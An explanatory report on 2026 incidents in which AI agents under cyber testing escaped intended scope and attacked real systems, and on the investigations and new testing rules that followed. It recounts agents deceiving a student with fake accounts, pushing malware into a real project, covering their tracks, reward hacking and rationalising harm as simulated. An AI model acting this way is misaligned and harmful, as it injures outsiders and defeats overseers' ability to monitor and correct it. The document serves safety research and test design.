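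OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) also mentions changes to the other company's systems, which Meta's quoted statement does not. An AI model wrote the OECD summary from press coverage, so it is weak evidence for that detail. A letter to Meta dated 7 August from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the affected organisation as undisclosed.

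Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a September NBC News report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. That made Google the fourth large American developer with such a case.

### AISI leaves the internet open

UK AISI's incident differed from those in Irregular's environments because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing, easier one to compare the two, with 122 runs in all. The exercise was therefore partly a test of the ranges, and Mythos 5, which caused most of the trouble, had been in use since June.

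According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents needed the internet to download tools. The developers' filters were off, as was standard in the institute's cyber tests. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems. This separation held, and no agent tried to break out. AISI applied finer controls on network traffic in all its other evaluations.

The prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. It included nothing about what the agents could or couldn't do on the open internet.

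AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI points out that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended, which is true overall but less so for Mythos 5. Nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, contained at least one unsanctioned action, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those rates need some caution because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public view. In its other unsanctioned action, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, although the set-up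 didn't work.

### A student argues with the agent

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent was looking for a way into the simulated network and came to believe that a real programmer's projects would provide one. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the programmer's email address used a domain that the agent had already seen in the test network's records, and the agent took this coincidence as a sign that the programmer was part of the exercise.

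One of the projects was myNetwork, a small network-scanning program that anyone can download from GitHub. The agent proposed a change to it that contained hidden malware. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because an attacker who corrupts a program can reach everyone who installs it.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to help with after failing to get an internship. Reuters (2026) reports that he spotted the malware and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then created a second account in the name of a German engineer and used it to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It also edited its earlier work to look innocent. Meanwhile, it sent emails and files to real people and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding assistants.

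Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion and stood by his accusation. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir later learned from AISI that he had been arguing with an AI.

AISI says that the attempts failed and that it has found no resulting real-world harm. However, the malware briefly gave the agent access to an isolated environment where a user who was suspicious of the code was testing it, according to a diagram in AISI's technical report described by Willison (2026). AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant.

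### Three days to notice, one hour to stop

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also suspended institute-wide access to four models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day.

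An hour is fast, and much better than OpenAI's response to its alert of 27 June. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had nothing watching the agents' actions as they happened. General network security caught the activity only because the agent used Tor. Otherwise, it might have continued until someone read the transcripts. The agent answered Demir's warning, so the warning must have come before AISI stopped the run. As far as anyone can tell, the people responsible for the test were still unaware of the attack when Demir, a student who knew nothing about the test, recognised it.

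AISI then contacted GitHub, the two developers and the people the agent had targeted. OpenAI says it heard on 3 August, six days after the discovery and a day before AISI published.

### The causes AISI accepted

AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for weaker models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had not built live monitoring for the evaluation. It had also given the agents no instructions about the internet or about deceiving people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

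Some agents on the new range also received the old range's prompt by mistake, so they wrongly believed that they could not solve the task within its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, as OpenAI concluded about its own agents. The mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had the correct instructions.

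Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets, but AISI writes that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. The severity may well have surprised the institute, which had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. The general danger was less surprising, because four days before the evaluation began, AISI's study of cheating had described an agent that tried to break into the institute's own systems through the open internet, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

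Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* had also warned that agents doing routine office work in a model company's network sometimes turned to offensive hacking.

### Who noticed, and after how long

The table sets these cases beside OpenAI's internal tests.

| Test | State of the internet connection | Who noticed the activity | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests (Hugging Face) | Sealed, then breached by the agents | Hugging Face; OpenAI separately, after an attack on its own network | About two days for Hugging Face; nine before OpenAI made the connection |
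| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | Wrongly thought sealed | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | Roughly three months for the oldest case disclosed in July; about seven for the January case |
| An OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | Wrongly thought sealed | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI gave no date for the run |
| A Meta model in Irregular's tests | Wrongly thought sealed | Unclear | Unclear |
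| AISI's cyber ranges | Open by design | Demir, who took the agent for a human hacker; AISI, through general security monitoring | Up to three days for AISI |

The longest delays came where the testers thought the environment was sealed, and so had little reason to watch for outside traffic. AISI knew its agents were online, and its ordinary network security was at least in a position to detect something odd. A tester who relies on a seal has to check it and keep watching in case the check was wrong, though this doesn't justify leaving tests open.

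### How responsibility divided between developers and testers

For its tests, Irregular built the environment and chose the name that matched a real company. Anthropic wrote the prompt with the false statement about internet access and supplied models without their usual filters. Either firm could have found the open connection. Anthropic's July post says that somebody should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and monitored the logs as they ran, and that both firms could have read the transcripts more thoroughly.

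The companies described the fault differently. Meta's spokesperson attributed it to Irregular, while OpenAI described a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding on both sides and said it would approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible. Axios corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), to say that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected.

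A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more self-critical, admitting that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the spring Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work as part of a company-wide effort, but that effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most tests, Anthropic ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of the transcripts.

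When Anthropic checked recent evaluations on its own systems, it also found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

Anthropic's account of who was to blame is the more convincing one. Three large developers used the same firm, Irregular, and apparently none of them checked for itself that the tests were offline before running models with their filters off, though each could have done so without relying on Irregular's word. A simple error by the supplier might have been enough to explain the trouble if only one customer had been affected. Because the developers all relied on one specialist, a single kind of mistake also spread across competing companies, whose safety tests look independent of one another to outsiders.

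Roles were divided more simply at AISI. The institute designed the range, wrote the prompts and decided to open the connection, and it has accepted responsibility for those decisions. The developers let it run their models without filters. OpenAI responded that it would review how it agrees on scope with testing partners and how it assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, which suggests that its existing procedures were fairly loose. In her letter, Senator Blunt Rochester asked Meta how it governs decisions to reduce safeguards for a test.

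*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes from the first of these cases that test environments are part of the threat and can't be treated as neutral. On that view, a developer that lends out a model without filters has to consider where it will run, and the testers have to consider everything the model can reach.

### The suspicion of a publicity stunt

Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as playing "dueling banjos" with their disclosures, and links to an earlier article that asked "Real worry or marketing?" The suspicion has some basis, since AI companies benefit when people think their products are formidable, and three of them made similar admissions within about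 two weeks.

It fails for the cases that outsiders can check. Hugging Face reported its intruder before OpenAI said anything. In the AISI case, Reuters corroborated Demir's story through archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, and GitHub confirmed that it had suspended the fake accounts. AISI had published an account of the episode without naming Demir or the project. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, although an institute that studies AI risks has some interest in people taking them seriously.

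The evidence for the incidents in Irregular's tests is weaker, because the companies have not named the affected organisations and the public has to rely largely on the developers' word. However, Anthropic has released the transcript of the PyPI attack and given METR access to the rest. If the incidents were a publicity stunt, three competitors would also have had to blame the same kind of fault at the same supplier. The incidents were poor advertising too, because they showed models getting in through weak passwords and companies failing to notice for months.

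Scepticism is more useful for the companies' explanations. In its July post, Anthropic listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and credited its newest model with stopping once it realised that its target was real. This explanation depended on Claude having sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, and the main evidence for that was Claude's own written reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed.

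## What investigators concluded about the models, August to October 2026

When Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed, it also changed its view of what had gone wrong. On 30 July it had blamed the break-ins from Irregular's tests mainly on an operational failure. On 31 August it reported two problems in the models themselves as preliminary findings, but still partly blamed the test set-up. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, presented those two problems as the main conclusion.

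Both are failures of alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting its limits. Anthropic calls one biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could hurt someone.

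Anthropic had seen milder cases of both. In a business test, Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, had described price-fixing as unethical and then persuaded itself to do it. But Anthropic's tests before release had given no sign of anything as severe as the summer's behaviour. The company had never run a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

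### Four methods and their limits

The investigators had transcripts of finished runs and wanted to know why the models had acted as they did. The simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning alongside its actions. But this shows only the reasons the model stated, which can leave out what mattered, as they did in AISI's study of cheating.

Researchers can also cut off a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question, such as whether the target is real, and record the model's answer. Doing this at many points shows how the answers change during a run. However, Anthropic found that a vague "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a direct question about the internet.

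Resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a transcript, depends less on the model's account of itself. Researchers change one thing in the transcript, such as adding a sign that a server is real, and let the model continue from there many times. If it attacks as often with the sign as without it, the sign made no difference to its behaviour. But the model starts with a history of harmful actions and may continue partly for that reason. In longer re-runs, another AI model also has to simulate the results of each action, and the simulation may be unconvincing.

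The last method is to examine the model's activations. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into English paragraphs and another that measures how closely the activations resemble the pattern that usually comes before a given word. The first tool's paragraphs can contain fabricated details, and the second tool gives only scores for single words.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. This preference is slightly odd, since the company had just retracted a conclusion drawn from a model's written reasoning. The re-runs seem to be better evidence, especially where they compare two conditions, because AI models did most of the grading, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort a single rate more than a difference between two rates.

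### How Mythos 5 treated the evidence

In the run that put a malicious package on PyPI, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time during the run.

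That gap doesn't measure bias alone, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt saying that the model had no internet access. A model that had read it had some reason to distrust realistic-looking results. Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions are harder to explain this way. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though it had seen more signs that the internet was real. It also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

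The model sometimes conceded a small chance of harm, and the researchers then asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

Researchers used the re-runs to test whether the model's stated belief affected its behaviour. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, they added evidence that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs, roughly the same as before.

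More direct interventions worked better. When the researchers inserted a plain statement that a server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the most recent text in the model's context, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The effect suggests that a rule at the top of the prompt may have little influence by the end of a run lasting a day or more.

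Examining activations added little. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation tool produced text indicating that the surroundings were real. Some of the tool's output described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing a justification at that moment, so the tool may just have been describing that text. Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own.

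### Opus 4.7 and the research model

When asked during the attack whether its target was a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to be there, on the grounds that the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. In re-runs, it questioned that permission only 1.5% of the time.

More evidence that the company was real did not deter Opus 4.7. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was several years old, the model still accessed the site in about two-thirds of re-runs, almost the same share as before. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut that share to 23%, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model read the site without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack on a real company's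 system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no authorisation. It could evidently work this out, but had not considered it before being asked.

The internal research model was more careful but still reached the wrong conclusion. Its target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model found the public internet while searching for it. It spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it had found was real, and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It had read 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model, given the same evidence piece by piece, read 66% that way.

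In July, Anthropic had credited this model with stopping once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. The original stop may have been luck, or the model may have been likely to stop eventually, since a small chance of stopping at each step adds up over a longer run. Anthropic doesn't know whether the steps are independent enough for that.

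Telling the model it could quit had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, the model quit in every re-run within four steps of finding its target gone. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January incident had also tried to quit. Its first attempt failed because of an error in Anthropic's testing software, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic has studied that case less closely but finds it the least worrying of the four, largely because the model tried to quit.

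### AISI re-runs the attack on the programmer

UK AISI investigated its own incident separately but exchanged findings with Anthropic, and both published on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues focused on the run in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malware into a real programmer's project.

A model can take in only so much text, so during long runs the testing software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary, and the model continues from that. AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. It removed words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was invented, and then added as many as 16 statements making it clearer that he was a real person outside the exercise. The model then started from each version and either resumed the task, with another AI model simulating the internet, or answered questions about the situation.

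With about four of the statements in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs when all 16 statements were in place. AISI then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

The edited summaries weren't entirely clear instructions, because they warned that the attack would hurt a stranger but still listed it among the next steps. Operators would also normally put limits on scope in the prompt. Even so, a cautious agent reading those notes would stop, or at least ask.

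GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 showed the same gap between answers and actions. All of them frequently continued the attack in situations where they had answered that it would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never did. The finding depends partly on the question. When AISI simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The models were also taking over an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, and a model that finishes an attack might not have started it.

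Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was fictional. The most common was that his project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, so he must be an AI himself. Another was that the clock showed 2026, which Mythos 5, a model released in June 2026, took as a sign that the world was fake. They found no bad arguments for the situation being real. Mythos 5 produced more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

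AISI concludes that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", which Anthropic calls bias. It suspects that the motive is to finish the task, and that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish. AISI couldn't check this because it didn't have the necessary information about training.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes it as calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had found no attempt by Claude to hide what it was doing in the earlier incidents, but in AISI's test the agent covered its tracks and argued back. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that it replied,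 "I don't think your warning is fair".

### Whether belief in a simulation is an excuse

If Mythos 5 sincerely thought that everyone it met was fictional, its actions look more like a mistake caused by careless test design than like misconduct. There is a decent case that it did think so. The prompts in Irregular's tests said there was no internet access, but the internet worked, and an elaborate simulation could explain both. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. Hacking exercises contain invented companies and planted clues, and in one case the invented company shared its name with a real one. Anthropic also says that many of its training tasks take place in simulations, which may make its models more likely to assume they are in one when they are unsure.

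This explains how the belief could have started better than it explains how the belief survived. Once it was online, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, even as it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise is unlikely to require. If its conduct had depended on the belief, weakening the belief should have changed the conduct. In Anthropic's re-runs, strong evidence of a real internet changed what the model wrote but left its actions about the same, and only an unambiguous statement made a large difference.

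The excuse also fits some cases better than others. AISI had not told its agents that they were offline. In one passage that Järviniemi and colleagues quote from their re-runs, Mythos 5 noted that it was on public GitHub and that another user there was real, but called the scene "presumably staged". The excuse does not apply to Opus 4.7, which knew the company was real.

If a model infers that anything is allowed in a simulation, that is a problem even when it really is in one, because it may draw the same inference when it is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, which was real work rather than tests, showed a model treating its situation as a simulation. A monitor that trusts a model's claim to be in a simulation can also be misled.

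The contradictory prompts probably make the incidents weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack or gives it false information about the internet. But they don't excuse hours of attacks on strangers by a model that could have checked that information. The testers also share the blame, despite the finding of misalignment. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared one failure, which was that nobody was monitoring the tests. UK AISI writes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves.

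### Replicating the behaviour in simulations

A handful of incidents can't show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic and AISI built new tests with Petri, a tool originally from Anthropic. In Petri, one AI model simulates the environment for another and makes up the results of that model's actions, and no real system is involved.

Anthropic's main version gave the model a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios in which the model's notes described earlier failed attempts at the task, and the figures below count only attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

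| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 32% |
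| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 had the worst results in both sets of figures. The two sets otherwise differ so much that neither can be read as the rate at which a model misbehaves. Anthropic counted several kinds of harm and designed its simulations to provoke them, which probably raised its rates.

Anthropic presents Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as an improvement. They did clearly better than Mythos 5, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The most important thing to explain in Anthropic's results is therefore why Mythos 5 did so much worse than its predecessors.

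Some of AISI's low figures are also less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was practical obstacles. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly gave the same reason when they held back. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the two newer OpenAI models more often wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. The first three models might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it may have been unable to finish some attacks.

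Anthropic found that the behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises. It gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in every replication, but its chart for this test shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

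### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed by rewarding cheating, as some of OpenAI's had. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. In April, before any of the incidents came to light, Anthropic had frozen its training tasks for about a month to overhaul them, and flagged more than 10% for problems such as cheating and broken instructions.

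To test how such tasks affect a model, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. The resulting model broke out of simulated sandboxes, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, it attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Anthropic ran eight production models, including Mythos 5, through the same simulation, and none of them attacked.

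The experiment makes it plausible that rewarding models for cheating can produce attacks like those by OpenAI's agents. It is weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which had a different training mix and behaved differently in the same simulation. Anthropic also searched the training records of Mythos 5 and found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 3% of episodes. The rate fell over time, when it should have risen if training had been rewarding such reasoning.

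Anthropic found one decision that it now regrets. It had developed some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, partly, it seemed, because the tasks made the model lazy. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it. Later experiments suggest that the tasks were not particularly to blame for the laziness and that leaving them out contributed to the misalignment. The difference in the pre-release tests was therefore in the right direction, though Anthropic had reasonable grounds to treat it as noise.

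In one of those later experiments, Anthropic gave a half-trained Mythos 5 a larger set of such alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale but did severe harm far less often in the simulated hacking exercise. Anthropic says it has found no definitive root cause.

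### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic thinks better training tasks and more alignment training explain the improvement since Mythos 5, but AISI isn't convinced. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement over whether newer models are better trained or better at recognising tests.

Two kinds of awareness can bias the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, in which case the test overstates the danger. In Anthropic's hacking replication, every severely harmful run included a statement, correct in that test, that the surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, can make it behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the test understates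 the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that evaluation awareness rose along with good conduct. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the newer Anthropic models. AISI thinks this awareness may partly explain the clean record of Opus 5.5 in the re-runs of its incident.

AISI says only that its data can't show whether training or test recognition explains the improvement. Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 from the same starting point is evidence for training. But it too measured behaviour in simulations, and the extra alignment tasks could have made the model quicker to recognise an alignment test as well as less biased. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need tests that the newer models can't tell from real work. UK AISI had earlier built a more realistic simulation on top of Petri,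 in which models considered much less often that they might be in a test.

GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. They still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, because models wrote this during the summer's incidents while attacking real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects a test. The zero for Opus 5.5 could mean that the model respects other people's systems, or that it behaved well because it recognised the test.

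## New rules for test environments, August to December 2026

Nobody could yet tell whether the newest models respected other people's systems generally or only when they recognised a test, so testers needed environments that protected bystanders even when a model misbehaved. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic, UK AISI and government agencies in the United States and Australia each published expectations for these environments. The documents respond to the same few failures, so many of their expectations are the same. They differ most on what a tester should do after something goes wrong.

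### Anthropic's conditions for its partners

After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. On 31 August it reported that these tests had resumed under new conditions. It had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the conditions, and said it was following them in its own tests too. Customers who use models with the filters on are exempt. Anthropic singles out cyber tests because they reward a model for persistence and getting round obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

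By default, a cyber test must now run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only connection allowed is to the model, and the access keys for that connection must stay outside the sandbox, presumably so that an agent can't find and misuse them. Someone must check this configuration before every evaluation. In Irregular's tests, both firms thought the machines were offline, and a short check by either would have shown that they weren't. Anthropic's wording is unclear about who must do the check, which is an odd gap in a rule that responds to a misunderstanding between two firms.

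A correctly configured sandbox can still contain an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did. Partners should therefore have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before they test it, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model is told to stop and report if it gets out, and a person supervises closely. The rehearsal has no internet connection, and the sandbox ideally sits inside a second one. Anthropic wants the rehearsal to be long, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and may well expose a weakness that only one run in a thousand finds. The rehearsal also depends on the model's effort, because a model that gives up after an hour may still find the way out twenty hours into the real test. In March, UK AISI had published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

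Partners also have to confirm that each task can be solved, at least in principle, since agents facing an impossible task are more likely to leave the permitted scope. This requirement would rule out many of the broken tasks in ExploitGym. But the best tasks for measuring a new model are often ones that earlier models failed, and an agent may be unable to tell a very hard task from an impossible one. A target can also go offline during a test, as one did after 24 hours in Irregular's tests, and a check made beforehand won't reveal that. Nine days after publishing the conditions, Anthropic reported that its research model reliably quit a broken task once it had permission. The August conditions did not include permission to quit, though it is easy to add to a prompt.

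Every prompt must set out the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Anthropic wants these phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the claim becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that real systems are real, as it may have in Irregular's tests. An instruction still applies if the model finds an open connection. However, it can lose its influence during a long run, as Anthropic later found when it re-ran the PyPI attack.

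The conditions therefore also require live monitoring of each run. The monitor, which may be an AI model or a set of fixed rules, follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. The agent is supposed to attack computers, so the evaluator has to give the monitor a description of the scope. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that most existing monitoring tools flag the model's legitimate attacks, so a tester has to find a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack".

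For its own tests, Anthropic built a monitor that looks for aggressive probing, attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks any such action before the agent's software carries it out, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar monitor into its higher-risk training tasks, which it had paused for several weeks. It had to change the design for training, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor.

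When a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. Live monitoring is therefore the main protection in these tests, where a missed alert could hurt someone.

### AISI's pause and restart

UK AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident and promised three changes before restarting them. Internet access had been the default on its cyber ranges, but under the new policy staff must justify it each time. UK AISI also began adding network controls that allow an agent some online actions and prevent others, and it promised live monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions.

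The remaining change was to test design. Evaluators should assume that a capable model may try to do more than it is authorised to do, and should limit in advance how far it could get. AISI also added checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. This is stricter than Anthropic's "in principle" standard. It would also exclude tasks that an agent can solve only by cheating, which may have included some in ExploitGym.

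On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work that week, about nine weeks after the alert of 28 July. Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and also tried to improve how the institute decides which risks to accept in a test.

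AISI called the work a first phase, and it covered only "most" evaluation activity. In August the institute had also begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. The audit matters for anyone relying on AISI's earlier results, because the institute had run other tests without a system built to monitor them live.

Eleven days later AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent for the whole industry. The British prime minister had promised the United Nations in September that Britain would work towards standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI argues that progress has outpaced several of the methods developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.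 Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, therefore describes the proposals as guidance on training as well as evaluation.

Including training makes sense because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training runs, and rules for pre-release tests alone would have missed those early warnings. But AISI says it hopes to establish good practice with developers rather than impose requirements on them. That practice could later inform formal technical standards.

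### American and Australian guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed advice on 16 October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices in five stages, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. ("Super intelligence" is the term the US government now prefers for such systems.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, Hale (2026) adds that they apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

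The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises its operator's explicit or implicit limits. AISI's prompt in July contained no rule about the open internet, but tricking a stranger into accepting malware would still count. An incident doesn't have to affect outsiders. By this definition, OpenAI had one in June, about two weeks before any of its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agencies also want testers to set criteria for near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without causing one.

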